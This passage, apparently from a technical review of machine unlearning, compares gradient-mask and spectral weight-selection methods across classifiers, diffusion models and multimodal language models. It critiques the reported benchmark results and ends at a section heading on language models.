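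To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes to read the sport from the model's internal state after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models. They compared fine-tuning only the MLPs in those layers with fine-tuning components that have a large effect on the output. They identified those components by causal tracing and by *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to approximate a similar test.

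The table shows the results of removing the sport of every basketball player from the model. The first two columns give accuracy on the forgotten players, so lower is better. The multiple-choice questions had four options.

| Components changed | Original question format | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
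| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Unlearning guided by attribution patching looked perfect in the original format, but the model still chose the right sport in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Changing the lookup layers instead reduced this to 11%. The lookup layers had a much smaller advantage over methods without localization, because changing the whole model or all the MLP layers brought accuracy close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

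In another experiment, Guo and colleagues edited a model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained it on the correct sports for half of them. Accuracy on the other half recovered to as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, but only to about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Here too, editing the whole model or random components worked about as well as editing the lookup layers. The benefit of editing the lookup layers may come largely from avoiding the components that output-based methods select.

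Guo and colleagues suggest that those methods favour extraction because it affects the answer most directly. On a second set of facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of the weights in the lookup MLPs. After such edits to the athletes' sports, probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. SalUn also ranks weights by their effect on the output, so its mask might have the same weakness in a language model, although Guo and colleagues did not test such a mask.

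### How both results can hold

Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of vectors spread over the MLP layers, so either set could influence both lookup and extraction, whereas Guo and colleagues compared different stages of the computation. The choice of neurons within a layer may matter little compared with whether unlearning acts before or after the model has retrieved the fact.

The studies also measured different outcomes. When Guo and colleagues edited facts and tested them in the format used for training, the choice of components made little difference, much as in the Lee study. It mattered when they used multiple-choice questions or retrained the model, neither of which Lee and colleagues tried. When Lee and colleagues ran unlearning on random vectors, the planted vectors kept the exact values that learning had given them, like weight a in the two-weight example, so the knowledge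 may have been easier to bring back. Retraining the models from both of their conditions would show whether targeting the vectors that store the knowledge makes forgetting more permanent.

### Is planted knowledge a fair model of ordinary knowledge?

Chang and colleagues provide some support for planting. They also ran their five attribution methods on text that models had memorized in ordinary training, then switched off the selected neurons to see whether the model forgot it. The methods ranked in the same order as on planted sentences. But the neurons selected for one memorized text also affected the model's memory of others, whereas LACUNA gives each group its own weights.

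How well gradients locate memorized text also depends on the kind of text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Switching off the neurons selected by integrated gradients removed the random strings effectively, but worked less well on the ordinary stories and damaged the model more. Licence numbers resemble the random strings, so a benchmark built on them may make knowledge look easier to isolate than it usually is. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes evidence that a memorized paragraph, unlike a single fact, has no single location in the model.

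Ghosal and colleagues also confined memorization to chosen neurons by masking gradients during training. Removing those neurons after training damaged the model's general abilities, because the rest of the network had come to depend on them. LACUNA's masks were less strict, since they let ordinary text change every weight, and its models kept their general abilities. A similar dependence could still develop in LACUNA's models, so the planted weights may not hold the knowledge on their own.

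Planted knowledge may also be an especially poor test of gradient masks, which could perform better on knowledge from ordinary training. Ordinary training uses gradients to change the weights, so a weight with large gradients on a text may be more likely to store part of it. LACUNA instead chose at random which weights would store the planted knowledge and blocked changes to the others, however large their gradients were.

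*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies vectors that encode concrete concepts in two language models, without planting the concepts first. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly ablating them removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to recover it. This suggests that storage location matters for ordinary knowledge too. The ablation shows that the models needed those vectors, but not that the concepts were stored only there.

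## Should the mask spare weights that retained data depend on?

SalUn computes its mask from the forget set alone, so it can select weights that the retained data depend on just as heavily. Several later methods also take the retained data into account. Most score better than SalUn, or than no mask, in their own experiments, but it is much less clear that sparing shared weights is the reason.

The table shows the absolute values of the gradients for three hypothetical weights. The forget-only rule changes a weight if its forget gradient is at least 0.1. The retain-only rule changes it if its retain gradient is below 0.1. The ratio rule changes it if the forget gradient is at least as large as the retain gradient.

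| Weight | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Ratio | Forget-only rule | Retain-only rule | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | change | freeze | change |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | change | freeze | freeze |
| C | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 | freeze | change | freeze |

SalUn's forget-only rule changes weight B, although B matters more to the retained data than to the forget set. The retain-only rule protects B but allows only C to change, which does little to make the model forget. The ratio rule picks A alone, which seems the best choice here. But a ratio ignores how large the gradients are. A weight with a forget gradient of 0.004 and a retain gradient of 0.001 would have a ratio of 4 and rank above A, even though changing it would have almost no effect on either set.

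### A mask computed from the retained data

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, argue for the retain-only rule. They begin with the reason that fine-tuning fails to forget, using linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and training finds the smallest, w_o. Fine-tuning looks for the nearest weights that fit the retained examples:

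$$w_t = \arg\min_w \lVert w - w_o \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_t = X_t^\top w$$

Here X_t and y_t are the inputs and targets of the retained examples used for fine-tuning. The original weights w_o already fit those examples, so they are the nearest solution. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the weights unchanged, and the loss on the forget set stays at zero.

Their remedy is to set some weights to zero before fine-tuning. In this model each weight belongs to one input feature. If the two sets use different features, zeroing the weights for the forget set's features gives the same losses as retraining. If they share some features, the developer has to decide what to do with the shared weights. Keeping them leaves the retain loss at zero and, by Ding and colleagues' analysis, hardly affects forgetting. Zeroing them makes the retain loss

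$$\lVert (I - P_t)\, w_*^{\text{lap}} \rVert^2_{\frac{1}{n_r} X_r X_r^\top}$$

where w_*^lap holds the true weights of the shared features, P_t projects onto the space spanned by the fine-tuning examples, and the subscript means that the loss is averaged over the n_r retained inputs X_r. From this they conclude that the mask should freeze whatever the retained data depend on:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\dfrac{\partial \ell_r}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta_o)\right| < \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

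The argument applies only loosely to SalUn, which lets shared weights move from their trained values while the retain loss constrains them, rather than setting them to zero. The harm in the formula also disappears if the fine-tuning examples span the whole retain set, and SalUn's classifier runs train on all of it.

Ding and colleagues tested the new mask with SalUn's loss on ResNet-18, so only the choice of weights differed. The table gives average gaps from retraining over five seeds.

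| Forget set | SalUn | Retain-only mask |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random photographs | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100, random photographs | 7.91 | 6.80 |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The retain-only mask did better every time, mainly because it improved forgetting. In theory, sparing shared weights should instead protect accuracy on the retained data and leave forgetting about the same. With random CIFAR-10 photographs, retain accuracy rose only from 99.62% to 99.72%, less than the variation between seeds, and test accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The improvement came from membership inference and from the error on the forget set, which rose from 2.4% to 3.2%, closer to the retrained model's 5.8%. On CIFAR-100, these two measures account for about 94% of the improvement.

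SalUn's mask and the retain-only mask probably overlapped less than two random masks would. Habbati and colleagues' overlap figures for CIFAR-10 imply that a mask for one class shares about 57% of its weights with a mask of the weights most important to the retained data. The retain-only rule selects the opposite half, so its mask would share only about 43% with SalUn's if both update half the network. Yet when the forget set was one CIFAR-10 class, their average gaps differed by less than 0.1, which is further evidence that the choice of weights matters little when a classifier forgets a class.

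### Weighing both sets

Huang and colleagues derive a rule that uses both gradients. They ask which small step brings the model's outputs closest to the retrained model's, as measured by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their approximate answer is

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \approx -\alpha\Big[\,p_f\, H_f H_r^{-1}\big(-\nabla \ell_f(\theta_t)\big) + p_r \nabla \ell_r(\theta_t)\Big]$$

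where α is the learning rate, p_f and p_r are the shares of the training data in the forget and retain sets, and H_f and H_r are the Hessians of the two losses at the retrained model. The forget loss ℓ_f gives each example its own weight. The expression combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The factor H_f H_r⁻¹ enlarges changes that the forget loss is sensitive to and shrinks those that the retain loss is sensitive to.

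Huang and colleagues see this factor as the theoretical support that SalUn lacked, although SalUn's mask corresponds only to H_f. Nobody can compute the factor without the retrained model, so their method, SFRon, substitutes a mask built from squared gradients at the original weights:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{(\partial \ell_f / \partial \theta_i)^2}{(\partial \ell_r / \partial \theta_i)^2} \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

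As written, the formula combines the gradients of all examples in a set before squaring. If the original model were exactly at the minimum of its training loss, its total forget and retain gradients would cancel for every weight, so the ratio would be the same everywhere and could not rank the weights. Real models avoid this because they stop short of the minimum. Squaring each example's gradient before averaging would also avoid it.

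Another difference is that SalUn's mask restricts both forgetting and repair, while SFRon's restricts only forgetting. For repair, SFRon trains all the weights on the retain set for a few steps, then moves them only part of the way from their earlier values to the trained ones. It also counts forget-set examples more heavily when their loss is still low.

Because so much differs, the ablation says more about the mask than the overall comparison with SalUn does. Huang and colleagues added the parts one at a time when forgetting a random 10% of Tiny ImageNet with Swin-T:

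| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| SalUn | 7.86 |
| Gradient ascent and retain loss together | 6.62 |
| Separate forgetting and repair steps | 5.83 |
| With example weights | 4.67 |
| With the ratio mask (full SFRon) | 3.85 |

The mask accounts for 0.82 points of SFRon's 4.01-point lead over SalUn. It raised retain accuracy by 0.4 points and test accuracy by 0.9, as expected from a mask that spares shared weights. But it also raised accuracy on the forget set from 95.5% to 97.0%, further from the retrained model's 85.3%. The average gap to the retrained model still shrank because the membership inference result moved 3.5 points closer to that model's.

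On CIFAR-10, adding the ratio mask reduced the KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models from 0.20 to 0.15, compared with 0.27 for SalUn. The 0.20 baseline used no mask, so a forget-only mask might have helped as much.

SFRon also took only 50 training steps on the small CIFAR-10 diffusion model, compared with 1,000 for SalUn, and had the better FID for four of the five classes tested. But a classifier still recognized 7.4% of its "cat" images, compared with 1.4% for SalUn. When the methods were used to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, the detector found three exposed body parts after SFRon and 46 after SalUn. In the sample images for the CIFAR-10 ablation, the mask and the example weights are added together, so the mask's share of the improvement in image generation is unknown.

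### Graded weights instead of a threshold

*WSS-CL* keeps SalUn's forget gradients but removes the cutoff. It multiplies each weight's update by

$$s_i = \big|\,2\,(\sigma(g_i) - 0.5)\,\big|$$

where g_i is the forget gradient and σ is the sigmoid function. Weights A, B and C would get multipliers of 0.29, 0.15 and 0.01. This does not address the problem of shared weights, because B still moves half as freely as A however much the retained data depend on it.

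The sigmoid also has little effect here. Its curve is almost straight for gradients this small, so the multiplier is about half the gradient. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's updates by their recent size, which would largely cancel out a fixed multiplier.

The rest of the method is quite different from SalUn. It first trains the model to give every class the same probability on forget-set photographs. It then alternates between ordinary training on the retain set and a contrastive loss, which pushes the features of forgotten and retained photographs apart. The study ran this procedure on ResNet-18 with no mask, a hard mask and the graded one. The figures are average gaps.

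| Forget set | SalUn | No mask | Hard mask | Graded mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 2.79 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 14.22 | 2.66 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 13.89 | 4.64 | 5.17 | 3.44 |

The new training procedure beats SalUn even without a mask, and adding a hard mask made it slightly worse in three of the four tests. The graded mask did best in all four, but its gain over no mask was larger than about 0.3 points only on half of CIFAR-100. The study doesn't report how much results vary between runs, and some of its arithmetic is wrong. For example, recalculating the reported 2.53 from the underlying accuracies gives about 2.62, which is almost the same as the result with no mask.

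The large lead over SalUn on CIFAR-100 is also uncertain, because Fan and colleagues reported an average gap of 7.54 for SalUn when forgetting 10%, about half the figure here. SalUn's scores for random forgetting on CIFAR-10 vary too, from 1.39 in Ding and colleagues' tests to 2.20 here and 3.03 in Huang and colleagues' tests. The published scores are therefore too inconsistent to rank the three alternatives.

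### Forgetting a face but keeping the facts

In a model that reads both images and text, the weights to spare can include some that hold knowledge about the person to be forgotten. The task in *MMUnlearner* is to make the model stop recognizing a person in photographs while still answering written questions that name that person.

The method compares two sets of questions. The target set T has questions about pictures of the people to forget. The preserved set P has written questions about those same people, together with picture questions and written questions about everyone else. The mask selects a weight if its squared gradient is at least as large on T as on P:

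$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{(\partial \ell_T / \partial \theta_i)^2}{(\partial \ell_P / \partial \theta_i)^2} \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each training step then moves the weights against

$$-\,m \odot \nabla \ell_f(\theta) + \nabla \ell_r(\theta)$$

As in SFRon, the mask restricts only the forgetting term. Without the mask, the method is ordinary gradient difference. Both training losses use only picture questions, so the written questions affect the result only through the mask. The threshold of 1 does not fix the update fraction, which was higher in Qwen2-VL-7B than in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the only other model tested.

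The experiments used two benchmarks. MLLMU-Bench has 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities, each with a portrait, seven picture questions and seven written ones. CLEAR adds generated portraits to TOFU's 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data about these people, then ran each unlearning method for the same number of passes at the same learning rate. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy on MLLMU-Bench, in percent.

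| Questions | LLaVA: original | LLaVA: no mask | LLaVA: MMUnlearner | Qwen2-VL: original | Qwen2-VL: no mask | Qwen2-VL: MMUnlearner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, pictures | 45.8 | 40.0 | 31.2 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 44.0 |
| Forgotten people, text | 38.4 | 33.6 | 34.2 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Retained people, pictures | 45.2 | 44.3 | 44.2 | 56.0 | 38.8 | 56.0 |
| Retained people, text | 37.5 | 31.5 | 35.1 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 55.7 |
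| Real world, pictures | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.7 | 77.3 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Real world, text | 54.9 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.3 |

On CLEAR, the scores for text measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

| Questions | LLaVA: original | LLaVA: no mask | LLaVA: MMUnlearner | Qwen2-VL: original | Qwen2-VL: no mask | Qwen2-VL: MMUnlearner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten people, pictures | 63.3% | 47.3% | 36.2% | 67.0% | 63.3% | 50.0% |
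| Forgotten people, text | 0.367 | 0.197 | 0.348 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| Retained people, pictures | 54.0% | 43.4% | 46.6% | 70.9% | 71.4% | 70.9% |
| Retained people, text | 0.352 | 0.220 | 0.338 | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| Real faces | 85.4% | 73.5% | 84.1% | 91.4% | 92.7% | 94.7% |

MMUnlearner made the model forget the pictures more thoroughly than gradient difference did in all four tests, and more than the other three methods tried (gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and a method that keeps the model's outputs on retained data close to the original's). In one example, the model unlearned with MMUnlearner called an architect in a photograph a marine biologist but still gave the right birth year in answer to a written question. Models unlearned with the other methods recognized the architect but got the birth year wrong.

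The evidence that the mask preserves text is more mixed. The clearest success is LLaVA on CLEAR, where overlap was 0.348 with the mask and 0.197 without it. On MLLMU-Bench, however, the same model lost 4.2 points on written questions about forgotten people, nearly as much as the 4.8 it lost without the mask. Qwen2-VL's overlap on CLEAR was initially so low that there was little to preserve.

The models also lost some utility. LLaVA's accuracy on pictures of retained people in CLEAR fell by 7.4 points, and both models lost two to three points on written questions about retained people in MLLMU-Bench. Small changes in settings sometimes reduced every CLEAR score to zero, so the study treats its CLEAR results as less decisive.

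The mask protects only what the preserved set covers. When the researchers updated only LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes images, accuracy on real-world pictures fell from 47.4% to 38.3%. They attribute the drop to the lack of real-world examples in the preserved set.

The comparison with gradient difference isn't quite fair, because MMUnlearner's mask uses written questions that the other methods don't use. Adding those questions to the retain loss of gradient difference would show whether a mask is the best way to use them. The study also has no forget-only or random mask, so its results don't show that the ratio itself is responsible for the improvement.

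### MMUnlearner in a broader comparison

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten methods for forgetting a tenth of the people in MLLMU-Bench. It tried nine combinations of settings each for MMUnlearner and gradient difference. The robustness score combines the results of several attempts to recover the forgotten information. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

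| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retrained | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 |

Gradient difference tied for first place and MMUnlearner tied for fourth. The mask improved utility by 0.011 but worsened forgetting by 0.042. However, the overall score separates models poorly. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scores only 0.010 below MMUnlearner, and gradient difference scores higher than retraining. Chen and colleagues treat small differences as descriptive, partly because they chose the settings on the same data they used for the reported results.

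The multiple-choice results for picture questions are more favourable to the mask:

| Model | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Gradient difference | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| MMUnlearner | 37.6% | 28.1% |

After gradient difference, the model answered almost none of these questions correctly for any of the invented people, including those it was meant to remember, yet its 4.1% counts as excellent forgetting on the benchmark. The mask prevented most of this damage, but the model's score on questions about forgotten people then fell by only 1.2 points, compared with 14.6 on LLaVA in the original study.

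Multiple-choice accuracy may be a poor measure of forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained models with and without the target facts and tested how well 13 measures separated the two groups. Multiple-choice accuracy scored 0.604, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. BLEU, which measures text overlap, scored 0.910. MMUnlearner's original results on MLLMU-Bench use only multiple-choice accuracy.

Written questions about the forgotten people test MMUnlearner's purpose most directly, because the method is designed to keep the knowledge needed to answer them. Chen and colleagues' score for these questions rises as the model loses that knowledge. It was 0.574 before unlearning, 0.594 after gradient difference, the unmasked counterpart, and 0.656 after MMUnlearner. MMUnlearner therefore removed more of the knowledge than gradient difference did, and only plain gradient ascent, which ruined the model,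 removed more of it.

The benchmark's different goal may explain part of this. Chen and colleagues count a correct written answer about a forgotten person as a leak, so MMUnlearner's robustness score rises when it loses that knowledge. Their tuning also did not reward keeping it. Other settings might have preserved more of the textual knowledge, perhaps with less forgetting of the pictures.

### Ratio or product?

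At the setting used for TOFU, WAGLE ranks weights mainly by the product of their forget and retain gradients. The products for weights A, B and C are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.0008, so WAGLE would rank B first. The ratio rule freezes B because the retained data depend on it more than the forget set does.

The two rules differ most on weights with a large forget gradient and a tiny retain gradient. A ratio rule ranks these weights highest. But the product of the two gradients can be small, so these weights may be among the 5% to 20% that WAGLE freezes at its best settings. Unlike spectral masks, neither rule considers whether the two gradients have the same sign.

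These approaches may conflict less than they seem to, because they use their masks differently. WAGLE's mask restricts the whole update, so the retain loss can repair damage only through the selected weights, which works better if some of them have large retain gradients. SFRon and MMUnlearner let the retain loss change every weight, so they can exclude shared weights from forgetting and still use them for repair. However, Ding and colleagues' mask restricts both losses and freezes the weights with the largest retain gradients, and it still did slightly better than SalUn, so repair does not seem to need those weights, at least in classifiers.

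No experiment described here compares a ratio mask with WAGLE's product on the same task while keeping everything else equal. The closest evidence comes from the TOFU experiments by Lee, Hwang and colleagues. MemFlex, which also compares forget and retain gradients but not by a plain ratio, scored below WAGLE on both models in those experiments, and a random selection beat both methods.

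## How does one selection rule fare on all three kinds of model?

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) tests one selection rule on classifiers, diffusion models and a language model. The rule selects directions within each layer's gradient instead of individual weights. On average, it scored better than SalUn on every image task and slightly better than the best existing methods on TOFU. But the image experiments don't include unmasked random labelling, and the language experiment doesn't include SalUn, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the selection.

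### Directions instead of weights

The weights of a typical layer form a matrix, with one row per output and one column per input. The layer's gradient is a matrix of the same shape. *Singular value decomposition* writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here v_i is a pattern across the layer's inputs, u_i is a pattern across its outputs, and the singular value σ_i measures how strongly the gradient links them. Each pair is a direction in which the layer can change.

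Spectral saliency unlearning (SSU), by Bai and colleagues, computes the gradient of the whole unlearning objective, including the retain loss, at every training step. It then decomposes each layer's gradient and updates the weights using only the strongest directions. The share of directions kept, called the *keep ratio*, is 70% by default.

A small invented gradient shows how this differs from a mask:

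$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 4 and 2. With a keep ratio of 50%, SSU drops the second pattern and updates all four weights with a gradient of 2. A mask that selects the half of the weights with the largest gradients would update the two weights whose gradients are 3 and freeze the other two. SSU therefore restricts how the weights move together, without freezing any particular weight. It still applies an ordinary threshold to biases and other weights that do not form a matrix.

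Unlike SalUn, SSU uses directions and the combined gradient, and it repeats the selection at every step. The study does not test an ordinary threshold applied to the combined gradient at every step, a comparison that would show how much the directions contribute.

The idea came from Muon, an optimizer that makes all directions of an update equally strong so that training explores rarely used ones. Earlier analyses had found that networks learn strong directions first and weaker, more specific structure later. Bai and colleagues reasoned that unlearning should do the reverse of Muon and avoid weak directions, where forgetting and retention may be entangled. The same findings could also support using weak directions, since what a network memorizes about one photograph is specific too.

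### When forgetting and retention cancel

The theory concerns weights whose forget and retain gradients largely cancel. Suppose a weight's forget gradient is 0.9 and its retain gradient is −0.8, so the combined gradient is 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves by −0.01. The forget loss falls by about 0.009, as intended, but the retain loss rises by about 0.008.

Bai and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step has such opposite effects whenever the combined gradient is smaller than the two separate gradients would allow if they agreed:

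$$|g_f + g_r| < |g_f| + |g_r| \;\Rightarrow\; g_f\, g_r < 0$$

Freezing the weight in the example gives up very little, because the step would have improved the combined loss by only 0.001.

Bai and colleagues present this as an explanation of why SalUn works, but SalUn's mask ignores the retain gradient and would select the weight in the example because its forget gradient, 0.9, is large. They describe the mask correctly in their review of related work but treat it as a threshold on the combined gradient in their theoretical section.

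The table compares the two rules at a threshold of 0.2. The comparison is for the case where the unlearning objective uses the same forget loss as SalUn's mask, apart from the sign, as in gradient ascent.

| Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Combined gradient | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss | Combined rule | SalUn's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.009 | +0.008 | freeze | change |
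| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.003 | −0.039 | change | freeze |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | −0.072 | +0.008 | change | change |

SalUn's rule freezes the second weight, although moving it would help both forgetting and retention. The third weight has a large combined gradient, but moving it still harms retention. It does as much harm as moving the first weight, but achieves eight times as much forgetting. A threshold on the combined gradient therefore excludes weights that achieve the least forgetting for the harm they do to retention, but still allows changes to others that harm it.

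For directions, the argument needs another step. Let a_i be the alignment of the two gradients along direction i, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The singular value of the combined gradient then satisfies

$$\sigma_i^2 = \lVert G_f v_i\rVert^2 + \lVert G_r v_i\rVert^2 + 2\,\lVert G_f v_i\rVert\,\lVert G_r v_i\rVert\, a_i$$

If the separate gradients are large and σ_i is small, a_i must be negative. A step can still improve both losses when the alignment is negative. Suppose one input feeds two outputs through two weights, with forget gradients of 0.25 and 0.97 and retain gradients of 0.25 and −0.97. The alignment is about −0.88, and the combined gradients are 0.5 and 0. The opposing gradients on the second weight cancel, so the step moves only the first weight, which improves both losses.

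The formal version of the theorem excludes this case by requiring stronger opposition when the two gradients are similar in size. Weak directions can therefore be harmless, and dropping them may discard useful updates. Bai and colleagues considered selecting directions by alignment instead, but this would require separate forget and retain gradients at every step. They say the theory describes the trade-off but does not predict how well unlearning will work.

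### Image classifiers

The classifier experiments used ResNet-18 and randomly chosen forget sets, with five seeds on CIFAR-10 and three on Tiny ImageNet. When re-measured, SalUn's average gaps were somewhat larger than the 1.15, 2.65 and 6.10 that Fan and colleagues originally reported.

| Forget set | Model | Error on forget set | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference | Average gap |
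|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | Retrained | 5.43% | 100.00% | 94.25% | 13.35% | 0 |
| | SalUn | 2.97% | 99.28% | 93.16% | 13.78% | 1.21 |
| | SSU | 2.94% | 99.38% | 93.26% | 13.38% | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | Retrained | 8.93% | 100.00% | 90.70% | 20.77% | 0 |
| | SalUn | 3.96% | 97.37% | 91.34% | 14.09% | 3.91 |
| | SSU | 6.93% | 94.86% | 89.43% | 16.86% | 3.21 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10% | Retrained | 40.58% | 99.98% | 59.90% | 73.97% | 0 |
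| | SalUn | 25.92% | 99.76% | 53.30% | 82.06% | 7.40 |
| | SSU | 43.49% | 99.76% | 51.30% | 83.64% | 5.35 |

SSU's improvement over SalUn on a tenth of CIFAR-10 was small but appeared with all five seeds, and a paired test gave a p-value of 0.034.

In the two cases with larger gains, the improvement came from more forgetting, and test accuracy fell by about two points. In theory, dropping conflicted directions should instead protect the model's other abilities. When half of CIFAR-10 was to be forgotten, the error on the forget set rose by 3.0 points, but the error on the retain set also rose by 2.5, so much of the extra forgetting was general damage. On Tiny ImageNet, the forget-set error moved much closer to the retrained model's, but test accuracy and membership inference both moved further away.

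It is also unclear whether SSU needs to drop any directions. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 to forget, Bai and colleagues varied the keep ratio:

| Keep ratio | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

Keeping 90% of directions did about as well as keeping 70%, given a standard deviation of about 0.2 at both settings. There is no result for keeping all of them or for dropping 30% at random. Either result would help show whether the weak directions are the right ones to drop.

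Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) did include unmasked random labelling in *DualOptim*. They removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from ResNet-18 and found an average gap of 2.80 without the mask and 3.47 with SalUn. Their method alternates between forgetting and repair, using Adam for forgetting and the model's original optimizer for repair. Each optimizer keeps its own momentum, so momentum from one kind of step does not carry over into the other. Adding this method to SalUn reduced the gap to 0.93. The gaps are not directly comparable with those of Bai and colleagues because the membership inference scores are on a different scale. Still, the optimizer made far more difference within *DualOptim* than spectral selection did on the same task.

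The two studies also rank SFRon, the ratio-mask method, differently. Its average gap was 0.51 in the DualOptim study, much better than SalUn's, but 2.04 in the spectral study, worse than SalUn's. Most of the other methods in the spectral study caused almost no forgetting. On Tiny ImageNet, seven of the eight methods other than SalUn and SSU left accuracy on the forget set above 98%, and the eighth, SEMU, reduced all accuracies to about 6%. These baselines were probably poorly tuned, so SSU's lead over them is weak evidence that it works better.

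SSU took 2.62 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.61 for SalUn. The times for retraining and four of the baselines match those in the SalUn paper to the hundredth of a minute, so they were probably copied from it.

### Diffusion models

On diffusion models, SSU selects directions only in the convolutional layers of the small CIFAR-10 model and the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion, which connect the prompt to the image. It uses a fixed mask like SalUn's for most other layers. The keep ratio was 50% for both models.

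The table shows averages over five classes for the small model and ten Imagenette classes for Stable Diffusion.

| Model | Method | Images still recognized | FID on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small diffusion model | SalUn | 0.60% | 20.57 |
| Small diffusion model | SSU | 0.20% | 15.72 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | ESD | 0.30% | 1.71 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | SalUn | 0.20% | 1.55 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | SSU | 0.20% | 1.24 |

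SSU's improvement over SalUn on the small model looks large, but the comparison uses previously published SalUn scores. All ten, a recognition rate and an FID for each class, are identical to those Huang and colleagues published in 2024. The DualOptim study also lists them and credits the earlier paper. SalUn's FID has ranged from about 11 to 24 across studies of this model, so part of SSU's 4.9-point lead could come from a difference in measurement.

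The learning rate is another possible cause. SSU used 0.00001, a tenth of the rate in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues' unmasked runs, which also preserved image quality, used rates between those two values.

For Stable Diffusion, Bai and colleagues did measure SalUn again, generating 300 images per class. SSU had the better FID for eight of the ten classes, but two of them account for 84% of the total improvement:

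| Forgotten class | SalUn, 2023 | SalUn, 2026 | SSU, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pump | 1.05 | 2.78 | 1.48 |
| Golf ball | 1.45 | 2.44 | 1.12 |
| Tench | 2.53 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Average of ten | 1.22 | 1.55 | 1.24 |

SalUn's score for gas pumps more than doubled between the two studies, while its score for tench fell by almost two thirds. SSU's lead comes mainly from two classes, and its average advantage on the other eight was only 0.06. With scores varying this much between studies, that lead could disappear in another run.

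Bai and colleagues also applied the spectral rule to different parts of Stable Diffusion. FID was 1.24 for cross-attention layers, 1.29 for convolutional layers, 1.29 for MLP layers and 1.28 for all of them together. They conclude that unlearning should target the parts that carry concepts. But the differences are small, and all four versions beat the SalUn rerun by a similar amount. This suggests that it hardly mattered where the rule was applied, or that the SalUn rerun was unusually poor.

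### A language model

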